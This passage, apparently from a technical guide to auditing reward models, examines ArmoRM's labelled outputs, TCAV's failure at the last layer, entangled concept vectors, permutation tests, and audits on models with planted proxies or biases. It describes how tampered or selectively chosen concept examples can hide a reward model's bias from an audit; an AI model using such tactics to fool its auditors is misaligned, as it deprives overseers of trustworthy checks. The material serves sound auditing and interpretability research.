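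In SARM, a head placed after layer 14 of a smaller, 28-layer model scored 62.5, and one placed after layer 28 scored 62.9. A linear head trained halfway through the network thus did nearly as well as one trained at the end, whereas the reward lens placed the Skywork preference about 90 percent of the way through. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that the lens measures when the score reaches $w_r$, not when the network has the information.

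The feature contributions sum exactly to the score, but an auditor still needs correct names to interpret them. Zhang and colleagues freeze the encoder but continue to train the layers below it on preference data, so a feature may come to respond to different text than it did originally. They name the features once this training is done, based on the texts that activate them. One feature with a positive weight (+0.000706) is named "ethical considerations", but its first example text is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Another, named "guidance and support", has two examples of the same kind. An auditor who looked only at the names would approve both features, but the examples are reason to add friendly closing lines to the list of candidate proxies and test them with matched pairs.

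Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. By construction, changing $w_i$ affects only responses in which feature *i* is active, so the experiment tests whether that feature is specific to safe answers. The test is only partial because the team pooled unsafe answers with everything unrelated to safety, which would make a shift in the unsafe answers' scores hard to see.

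### Do ArmoRM's outputs measure what their labels say?

Some developers design the reward head to give separate, named scores. To build ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze a trained reward model and fitted 19 linear outputs to ratings from eight datasets. Each output is $r_i = w_i\cdot h$, with its own weight vector $w_i$. Five outputs predict ratings from the HelpSteer dataset (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), five predict ratings from UltraFeedback, one rates safety, three rate overall quality and five rate code.

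Each output is labeled with the quality whose ratings it was fitted to, but it may not respond to that quality alone. Wang and colleagues report that most of the outputs correlate highly with verbosity.

*Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, calculated the correlations on 1,600 responses from a public preference dataset. Of the 171 pairs of outputs, 25 had a rank correlation above 0.7. Helpfulness and correctness reached 0.943, and complexity and verbosity 0.773. The weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, which may seem to rule out such overlap but doesn't. The covariance of two outputs is

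$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_i\cdot h,\; w_j\cdot h) = w_i^\top\, \Sigma\, w_j$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If helpful responses are usually also correct, the hidden state moves in both directions at once, and the outputs rise together even when $w_i\cdot w_j = 0$.

This post is a weak source. LessWrong rejected it automatically under a rule against text written with AI, and some of the output names it lists, such as "engagement" and "depth", are not among ArmoRM's 19 official names. The five HelpSteer outputs match the official list, so their results are the most usable.

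The post tests the five outputs on HelpSteer2, a newer dataset with the same rating categories, using pairs in which one rating differed by at least 2 points on a 0-to-4 scale and the others by at most 1. The table gives the share of pairs in which the output matching that rating gave the higher-rated response a higher score.

| Output | Correct on pairs that isolate its label |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 95.0% |
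| Complexity | 85.7% (35 pairs) |
| Coherence | 67.1% |
| Helpfulness | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 64.5% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the verbosity and complexity outputs measure roughly what they are named for. The coherence, helpfulness and correctness outputs do so only weakly, and helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same measurement. On the 200 pairs that isolated helpfulness, the outputs that the post calls safety and instruction-following were right 71 percent of the time. Their lead over the helpfulness output is too small to show that they are better, but an output specific to helpfulness should have been clearly ahead.

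The post also tested the outputs on ordinary preference data, where the helpfulness output matched the human choice only 42.9 percent of the time and the verbosity output 39.0 percent. These figures don't show that the outputs are wrong, because the data mixed comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, where a refusal often wins. A good measure of verbosity should also score the longer answer higher even when people prefer the shorter one. To check an output's label, an auditor needs pairs that isolate the labeled quality.

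### Why routing weights mislead

ArmoRM combines its 19 outputs with a gate, a small network that reads the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. Researchers call this a mixture of experts, although each "expert" here is a single linear output. There are four reasons not to treat the weights as an explanation, for example by taking a high weight on safety to mean that the model judged safety.

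The gate's weights are not the final coefficients. To counter the bias towards long answers, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity output $r_v$ from every output, with the multiple $\lambda_i$ chosen so that the adjusted output has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. With gate weights $g_i$, the score is

$$R = \sum_i g_i\,(r_i - \lambda_i r_v)$$

so the real coefficient on verbosity is $g_v - \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$, which can be negative even though no gate weight is. Wang and colleagues' model card for ArmoRM gives an example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The coefficient on verbosity is −0.109.

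The largest coefficient in that example is 0.199, on code complexity, although the prompt has nothing to do with code. Wang and colleagues trained the gate only to rank pairs correctly, so the loss does not reward putting weight on the relevant output. When outputs are correlated, many sets of weights rank pairs equally well. If two outputs always agreed, weights of 0.6 and 0.1 would give the same scores as 0.1 and 0.6, and training could produce either.

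The weights also don't reflect how much each output varies. An output with a weight of 0.5 that differs by 0.01 between two responses contributes 0.005 to the score gap. One with a weight of 0.05 that differs by 0.3 contributes three times as much.

The gate depends only on the prompt, so both responses get the same weights, and the weights alone can't explain why one response beat the other. An auditor should report each final coefficient multiplied by the difference in its output between the two responses, and test whether each product's label is accurate.

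The layer-by-layer split does work on ArmoRM if the auditor computes a separate direction for each prompt *x*. With final coefficients $\alpha_i(x)$, the score is $w(x)\cdot h$ plus a constant, where

$$w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} \alpha_i(x)\, w_i$$

Both responses share this direction, so the whole decomposition still applies. By default, Nadaf's library approximates the direction with the plain average of the 19 weight vectors. The average gives verbosity a coefficient of +1/19, or about +0.053, whereas the model card's example has −0.109. Attributions along the average direction, including those behind the −0.027 for ArmoRM, can therefore credit a layer for verbosity when verbosity lowers the model's actual score.

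## Testing named concepts with TCAV

In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the auditor names a concept, such as confident tone, uses examples of it to find a direction in the network's activations, and checks whether moving along that direction raises the output. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor gets the directions first and then has to work out what each one means. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed TCAV for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, to answer questions such as how much stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra.

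No published study appears to have run TCAV on a reward model. The closest work is the concept analysis in Nadaf's reward-lens library, which uses a simpler measure. An auditor therefore has to adapt TCAV, and it gives useless scores at the layer where most reward-model analysis is done.

### From examples to a score

The original procedure has six steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random examples. The concept does not have to be one of the network's own labels.
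2. Choose a layer and record its activations *h* for every example.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), *v*, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards the concept examples and has length 1.
4. Take the inputs of one class, such as all the zebra photographs. For each input *x*, compute the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the class output *g* changes as the activations move along *v*:

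$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{g(h+\epsilon v)-g(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g(h)\cdot v$$

5. The TCAV score is the fraction of these inputs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random examples, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

A score near 1 means the concept raises the output for almost every input in the class, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

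Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept they could check independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but relied on the caption for cucumbers in some cases. TCAV scores for the two concepts closely matched this pattern. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps from the same networks identified the more important concept only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

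The researchers in this experiment already knew which two concepts to compare, but an auditor's list of concepts to test may not include the right one. Adebayo and colleagues later tested concept methods on planted artefacts that the user did not know about.

### Replacing the class with a set of responses

To apply TCAV to a reward model, the auditor replaces the class output with the reward *r*. A reward model has no classes, so the auditor also chooses a set of responses, and the TCAV score describes only that set. Separate scores for different kinds of prompt are useful because a bias can be strong for how-to guides and absent elsewhere.

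Suppose the part of the network above the chosen layer computes $r = h_1h_2$ from two activations, and the CAV for confidence is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of *r* is $(h_2, h_1)$, so the directional derivative is $0.6h_2 + 0.8h_1$. For five responses:

| Activations $(h_1, h_2)$ | Gradient | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| (−1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
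| (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | −1.0 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on each derivative's sign, so 0.2 and 1.4 count equally. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the derivatives instead, and *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of how concepts affect text models, does so.

The size of the average derivative is especially useful for a reward model because it gives a prediction the auditor can check. In the example, the average derivative is 0.4 reward points per unit of movement along the CAV. If confident and plain versions of the same answers lie 0.5 units apart along the CAV on average, the predicted effect of confidence is about 0.2 points. The matched pairs from the rewriting tests measure that effect directly. If the measured effect is very different, either the CAV does not represent confidence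 or the network responds to confidence too unevenly for a derivative to capture.

In the early layers of a text model, the vector at the last token may contain little about the rest of the response. An auditor working there can average the activations over the response's tokens to find the CAV, then shift the activations at all of those tokens together along it. The directional derivative becomes a sum over tokens, $S = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} r\cdot v$.

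The concept examples should also come in pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with the concept and one without. If the confident examples are medical answers and the others are poems, the CAV will encode topic as well as tone. Moving along it could then change *c*(*x*), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt and that training never constrained. With pairs, the auditor can skip the classifier and use the average difference between the two responses' activations as the CAV. Directions like this are also useful for repairing the reward model.

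### The trap at the last layer

Most of the tools for decomposing a reward work at the final hidden state, but TCAV fails there. The reward head is linear, so the gradient of the score is $w_r$ for every response, and every response has the same directional derivative:

$$S(x) = w_r\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is therefore 1 if $w_r\cdot v$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Testing more responses doesn't change the score, because each one gives the same value, $w_r\cdot v$.

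A TCAV score of 1 can look like overwhelming evidence even when the concept is barely aligned with $w_r$. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, the cosine between $w_r$ and a random direction is typically about 0.016 (1/64) in magnitude. A concept with a cosine of 0.02 is barely above that level, but it gets a TCAV score of 1, the same as a concept with a cosine of 0.9. Drawing new random examples does not help if the CAV is stable, because all 500 runs return 1. An image classifier with a linear output layer has the same problem at its last hidden layer.

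The normalisation that most models apply before the head makes the gradient vary a little. Let $\hat h$ be *h* scaled to length 1, and let *s* again be the size that the normalisation divides by, with its learned constants folded into $w_r$. The derivative at the point just before the normalisation is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{s}\Big[w_r\cdot v - (w_r\cdot \hat h)(\hat h\cdot v)\Big]$$

The derivative along *v* is positive when the cosine between $w_r$ and *v* exceeds the product of the cosines between $w_r$ and *h* and between *h* and *v*. If those last two cosines are 0.2 and 0.3, their product is 0.06, so a concept with a cosine of 0.3 to $w_r$ still has a positive derivative. The sign can differ between responses only when the concept is barely aligned with $w_r$, so an intermediate TCAV score at this layer mostly reflects the rescaling.

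For the last layer, then, the auditor should report the cosine instead of the TCAV score. The auditor should use TCAV at lower layers, where several nonlinear layers lie between the activations and the reward. In a 32-layer model, layers 8, 16 and 24 would be a reasonable start. At each layer, the auditor should check that the classifier can separate held-out concept examples from other examples. In the image networks that Kim and colleagues studied, the classifiers could recognise colours at every layer but recognised objects and people better in the higher ones.

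### Six concept vectors in reward-lens

Nadaf built vectors for six concepts from pairs of responses and measured two things for each. One was its cosine with $w_r$. The other, which he calls the causal slope, came from adding the vector to the last token's activations at six strengths between −2 and 2 and fitting a line to the change in score. The ratios in this table are the slope divided by the cosine:

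| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
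| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

On Skywork the ratio of slope to cosine is about 2.9 for all six concepts, as one would expect if Nadaf added the vectors at the last layer. Adding $\alpha v$ there changes the score by $\alpha\, w_r\cdot v$, which is α times the length of $w_r$ times the cosine. The ratio is then the length of $w_r$ for every concept, apart from the effect of the normalisation. Nadaf does not state which layer he used for these results, but the library's default is the last one. If he had added the vectors earlier, the later layers would probably have treated the six directions differently.

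If so, the slopes are the cosines in different units and add no causal evidence. The same applies to the straight lines Nadaf got when he plotted the score against the strength of the added vector. He takes them as a strong sign that the network represents agreement as a linear direction, but with a linear head, a random vector would also produce a straight or very nearly straight line.

The ratio varies on ArmoRM, but this isn't evidence of anything deeper. The cosine uses the library's averaged direction, not the one that produces the score and therefore the slope. The small cosines also can't show that ArmoRM ignores these concepts.

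The signs on Skywork are suspicious too, because confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both vectors point towards a higher score. The model may reward both, or all six vectors may share a component unrelated to their names, for example if the positive examples were better written or more detailed. The second explanation is plausible because Nadaf's directions for four quality dimensions, also learned from pairs, had cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 with each other on Skywork. In his rewriting probes, Skywork also scored confident and longer versions lower, although each probe used only two or three pairs.

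Computing the cosines between the six vectors would help settle this. A relative CAV would also help. In this extension from Kim and colleagues, the classifier separates two concepts from each other instead of one concept from random examples. A relative CAV trained to separate confident from hedged answers would leave out whatever the two sets have in common.

### When long answers are also confident

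A CAV encodes everything that separates the concept examples from the others, so it can be entangled, meaning that it also represents another concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed how entanglement makes TCAV scores misleading. They trained networks on synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes to recognise classes such as striped triangles, which depend only on texture and shape. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common in training, only the CAVs for stripes and triangles had high scores for the striped triangle class across several layers.

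They then trained a network on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. The CAV for red now also had a high score. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have used colour. The red CAV scored highly because it had come to resemble the triangle CAV.

Length and confidence could produce the same error in a reward model. Suppose one activation represents length and another represents confidence, and the gradient of the reward is (1.0, −0.5) for every response under study, so the model rewards length and mildly penalises confidence. The concept activation vector (CAV) in this example is the scaled difference between the average activations for the concept examples and the comparison examples.

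| Examples | Average of confident answers | Average of plain answers | CAV | Directional derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers are also longer | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | +0.35 | 1 |
| Both sets are equally long | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.50 | 0 |

An auditor using the first set of examples would conclude that the model rewards confidence. Lowering the scores of confident answers to fix this would make the real fault worse and leave the length bias unchanged.

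An auditor can check in several ways whether a CAV encodes more than its named concept. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts, and another test follows from their definition of entanglement. The auditor takes long and short answers that are equally confident and projects their activations onto the confidence CAV. If the long answers score consistently higher, the CAV also encodes length. The auditor can also sort unseen responses by their similarity to the CAV and read the ones at each end. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

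If the confidence CAV *v* overlaps with a length CAV *u*, the auditor can remove the overlap by using $v - (v\cdot u)u$. In the example, a clean length CAV of (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.71), and the derivative becomes −0.35, which has the right sign. But if the auditor built the length CAV from the same mismatched answers, it is also (0.71, 0.71), and the subtraction leaves the zero vector.

Better examples can't separate two CAVs if the network itself does not distinguish the concepts. In a third set of pictures, red and triangles always appeared together, and the two CAVs became almost identical. A reward model is less likely to have this problem, because it starts as a language model pretrained on text that includes both short confident answers and long hesitant ones. So an auditor who finds entangled CAVs has reason to suspect the examples first.

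### How the examples define the concept

The examples without the concept matter as much as those with it. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. They built CAVs for features that doctors use, such as irregular streaks, from 70 images per concept. With random images as negative examples, the classifiers behind the CAVs were right 50 to 65 percent of the time, so some were no better than guessing. With images that experts labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60 to 75 percent.

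But the new CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were often more similar to each other than to any other concept's CAV, probably because they now shared the same negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores, even though many scores were consistent across layers and the irregular features scored highly for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. An auditor should therefore not accept a CAV just because its TCAV score makes sense. Accuracy on unseen examples and the cosine similarity between the CAVs of opposite concepts are better tests.

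With text data, the negative examples can confound the concept with authorship. If the positive examples are answers that a language model rewrote to sound confident and the negative examples are the human originals, the CAV may separate machine-written from human-written text. Rewriting twice, as in RATE, avoids much of this problem because the same model writes both versions.

A CAV can also encode a concept's position. In the same study, the CAV for dark borders around a skin photograph mostly represented borders at the top. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAVs for such artefacts more accurate. In text, if a set of confident examples all begin with "Certainly", the CAV could represent that opening word instead of confidence, so the auditor should vary where and how the examples express confidence.

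### Layers that disagree

TCAV can give opposite results at different layers of the same network. Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" appeared to raise the network's output for the class "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next. The concept classifiers were over 93 percent accurate at every layer, so the network clearly represented crosses in all of them.

They also proved that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the layers between them compute a linear function plus a function that repeats at regular steps along the first vector. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this. A CAV at layer 8 and a CAV at layer 24 therefore test different versions of the concept, even if they are trained on the same examples.

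To measure how common the problem is, they took the scores that passed the significance test and calculated the share of layers in which the concept scored above random CAVs. The consistency score is

$$|2(\text{share}-0.5)|$$

so it is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. With three layers on one side and one on the other, it is 0.5. The average was 0.84 on the synthetic pictures and 0.87 on a network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5 and 2.1 percent of cases. But 23 and 14 percent of cases had a score of 0.5 or lower, which is too many for an auditor to rely on a single layer.

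The remedy is to compute CAVs at several layers and report all of them. When good CAVs disagree, there is no rule for which layer to trust. In the melanoma network, moving along the CAV for a ruler in the photograph raised the output at one layer and lowered it at a later one, although the CAVs' accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers. In a reward audit, the rewriting test can settle such a disagreement because it measures the whole network's response.

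### Random variation and α-TCAV

A CAV also changes with the random examples it is trained against. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) used a CAV for "tail" to retrieve pictures of cats. Across 50 random seeds, the share of cat pictures it found ranged from 18 to 86 percent. When they pushed the concept and random examples further apart before training and averaged several classifiers, the range narrowed to 62 to 90 percent. Their random examples were noise, so the variation may be smaller with real images.

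Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild assumptions that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables and two text models. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as *N* grew. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose directional derivatives are so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV changes whether they count toward the score.

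In the worked example, turning the CAV by 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), would change the derivative for the response at (1, −1) from 0.2 to −0.2. That one sign change would lower the TCAV score for the five responses from 0.8 to 0.6.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random examples into several sets, computing a score from each and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of sets. If the auditor needs the direction itself, for example to remove it, they recommend computing a single CAV as a difference of averages, using as many examples as possible.

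Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against splitting. Each CAV then rests on fewer examples and is noisier, which pulls the averaged score towards 0.5. They use all the examples for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of responses, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of $S(x_i)$ caused by noise in the CAV. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, under a Gaussian model with no prior preference for either sign. A derivative close to zero counts as about half a vote. As κ grows, the score approaches ordinary TCAV. Setting κ to $1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the same average score as splitting the examples into *s* sets, and the variance is no larger.

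If the two entries of the CAV in the worked example have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $\tau_i$ is 0.2 times the length of the response's gradient. The five votes become 1.00, 0.99, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.76, and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.71.

Averaging over several sets suits yes-or-no votes, and smooth votes make it unnecessary, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. With matched pairs, an auditor can estimate $\tau_i$ by resampling the pairs, recomputing the CAV each time and recording how much each response's derivative varies. But the smooth score still measures certainty about the sign. A tiny effect estimated very precisely gets a score near 1, so the average derivative belongs next to the score. The smooth version also has the same problem at the last layer, because all responses there still share one derivative.

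### A stricter significance test

The t-test in the original method is too easy to pass. With 500 runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average is 0.0045. An average score of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5, so the concept counts as significant. The runs also reuse the same concept examples, so their scores can be consistent even if those examples define a meaningless direction.

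Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried the test on concepts and classes that should be unrelated, such as colour for the class "apron" and texture for the class "great white shark", and found a significant effect in 100 percent of cases. They picked the pairs by intuition, so a few of these effects may have been real, but an auditor can't use a test that never rejects a concept.

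They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept examples, trains a new CAV and computes its score, then repeats this for a total of 500 shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real CAV's score. After correction for multiple tests, this found no effects in the unrelated pairs. With matched pairs, the auditor can shuffle the labels by randomly swapping which response in each pair counts as confident.

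The permutation test also helps catch misleading TCAV scores at the last layer. Without a final normalisation, every CAV there scores 0 or 1, so every shuffled score is exactly as far from 0.5 as the real one, and the p-value is always 1.

Pfau and colleagues also tested whether the directional derivatives match real changes in a network's predictions. They trained a network on tissue images in which cancerous samples had higher contrast, then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 percent and recorded how much the prediction changed. The directional derivatives had a rank correlation of −0.09 with these changes, no better than chance. Taking a step along the CAV and recomputing the output gave a correlation of 0.85.

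The size of the step matters. In the worked example, a step of length α changes the score of the response at (−2, 1) by

$$-\alpha + 0.48\alpha^2$$

which is −0.52 for a step of 1 and +1.32 for a step of 3. Pfau and colleagues used a step of 10 and found their results insensitive to values between 1 and 10, but that need not hold for another network. A natural choice for a reward model is the average distance between the two versions of a matched pair, since larger steps may produce activations that no real response would.

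### Tampered examples

TCAV relies on a few dozen concept examples, and whoever supplies them can manipulate the result. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) altered the pixels of concept images very slightly so that their activations moved towards those of unrelated images. Such changes made scales appear much less important to a network's recognition of snakes, and made corgis, dumbbells and bubbles appear important for recognising honeycombs.

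Brown and Kvinge repeated each test with 70 sets of random images, but averaging over them gave no protection, because the altered concept images were the same every time and kept the false result stable. The attacker didn't need access to the network being tested either, since images altered to fool one network also hid the importance of stripes for zebras in two networks with different architectures.

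Text is harder to alter invisibly than an image, and nobody appears to have tried this attack on a reward model. But a developer who supplies the examples for an audit could get a similar result by choosing them selectively. If the model rewards length, for example, the developer could pick confident answers that are also unusually short. Auditors should write or collect their own examples. They can also build a second CAV for the same concept from an independent source. If the cosine similarity between the two CAVs is low, at least one of them represents something other than the concept.

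## Trying the audit on models with a known planted proxy

When an audit finds nothing, either the reward model has no proxy or the audit missed one. Auditors can estimate how often they miss proxies by running the same audit on models in which a colleague has planted a known proxy. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

### What a clean result is worth

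An audit's detection rate is the share of models with a proxy in which the audit finds it. Its false-alarm rate is the share of models without the proxy in which the audit reports it anyway. An auditor needs both numbers, because a method that reported a length bias in every model would have a detection rate of 100 percent but be useless.

Suppose that 30 of 100 reward models reward confident wording for its own sake. Three audits with different rates would give these results:

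| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Clean results | Proxies missed | Chance of a proxy after a clean result | Chance of a proxy after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 69 | 6 | 9% | 77% |
| 50% | 30% | 64 | 15 | 23% | 42% |
| 30% | 30% | 70 | 21 | 30% | 30% |

The audit in the last row raises an alarm equally often whether or not the proxy exists, so its result changes nothing. In general, with detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, a clean result multiplies the odds of a proxy by

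$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

For the first audit this factor is 0.22.

Small trials estimate these rates poorly. If an audit finds the proxy in all 10 planted models and raises no alarm on 10 clean ones, the 95 percent bounds are still as low as 74 percent for the detection rate and as high as 26 percent for the false-alarm rate. At those rates, a clean result would lower the chance of a proxy from 30 percent to 13 percent. With the bounds from perfect results on 30 models of each type, it would lower the chance to about 4 percent. The rates also apply only to proxies like the planted one, so a trial with a planted keyword is weak evidence of how well the audit detects a preference for flattery.

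Repeating an audit and reporting every finding from any run raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes audits of language models with a planted preference for owls or for Fanta. In about 25 percent of sessions, the automated auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. In about 60 percent of those sessions, it reported nothing else. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm in five sessions is about 76 percent.

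### Planted artefacts in image models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on data with planted artefacts and tested whether explanation methods would expose the artefacts. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs sorted by breed. They added a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of only one class, such as the pre-puberty class of the hand X-rays.

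They then checked that each network had learned the artefact. They took images without the artefact that the network had put in another class, added the artefact, and counted how often the prediction switched to the artefact's class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85 percent of the time and normal if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for every artefact and class. Without this check, a failure to detect an artefact could mean that the network had never used it.

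The tests covered three families of explanation methods. The feature attribution methods were raw gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The concept activation method was TCAV. The third family ranked training images using influence functions, which estimate how much each image affected a prediction.

For the attribution maps, they made four comparisons:

- **Known-signal detection** compares a spurious network's map of an image that contains the artefact with an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. A high value is good.
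- **Cause for concern** compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network on images without the artefact. A high value means that someone looking at ordinary images would see nothing wrong.
- **False alarm** compares the maps of a normal and a spurious network on images with the artefact. A high value means that a sound network looks faulty.
- **False alarm against the ideal** compares the normal network's map with the ideal map for the spurious one. Again, a high value is bad.

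The measure is structural similarity, which is near 0 for two random images. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. For the hospital tag, the results were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
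| Hands: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hands: false alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs: known-signal detection | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs: cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Dogs: false alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Dogs: false alarm against the ideal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but almost as strongly for networks that did not rely on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than those of networks that relied on the tag (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would learn little more than that the image had a tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

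Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps give no warning on ordinary images, but their numbers support this less clearly. Except for guided backpropagation, the cause-for-concern values in the table are 0.35 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by their own scale, so the maps of spurious and normal networks did differ. However, an auditor usually has no normal network to compare with the suspect one. The difference may also not come from the artefact, since two normal networks trained from different random starting points may produce different maps.

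TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the list of concepts included the artefact. It also raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. When the list contained only ordinary concepts, such as clinical features of the bones, a statistical test could not distinguish the scores of spurious networks from those of normal ones. A reward-model auditor who runs TCAV only on confidence, formality and politeness should therefore not expect it to reveal a preference for bullet points.

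Training-example ranking responded to all three artefacts, but only if the user started from an image that contained the artefact. It can also give false reassurance, because a common quality measure, the share of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image, rises when the model relies on an artefact.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible artefacts. The median ratings were:

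| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores without a warning gave it a 3, so they were hesitant. The warning also lowered the median rating of the normal network from 4 to 3 among people with TCAV scores and those with no explanation, so part of its effect was to make people more suspicious in general.

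All these experiments used images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar test by Bastings and colleagues on text classifiers, in which an attribution method's success depended on the task and the planted shortcut.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the metrics for known-signal detection, cause for concern and false alarm are hard to interpret and not comparable between families of explanation. They tested the metrics on artificial explainers. One that produced heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996 respectively, while an ideal explainer scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990, so the metrics barely separated a perfect method from a useless one. The high scores for noise conflict with a check by Adebayo and colleagues, in which two random images had a similarity below 0.001. Part of the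 problem may lie in how Cardozo and colleagues applied the similarity measure to their images.

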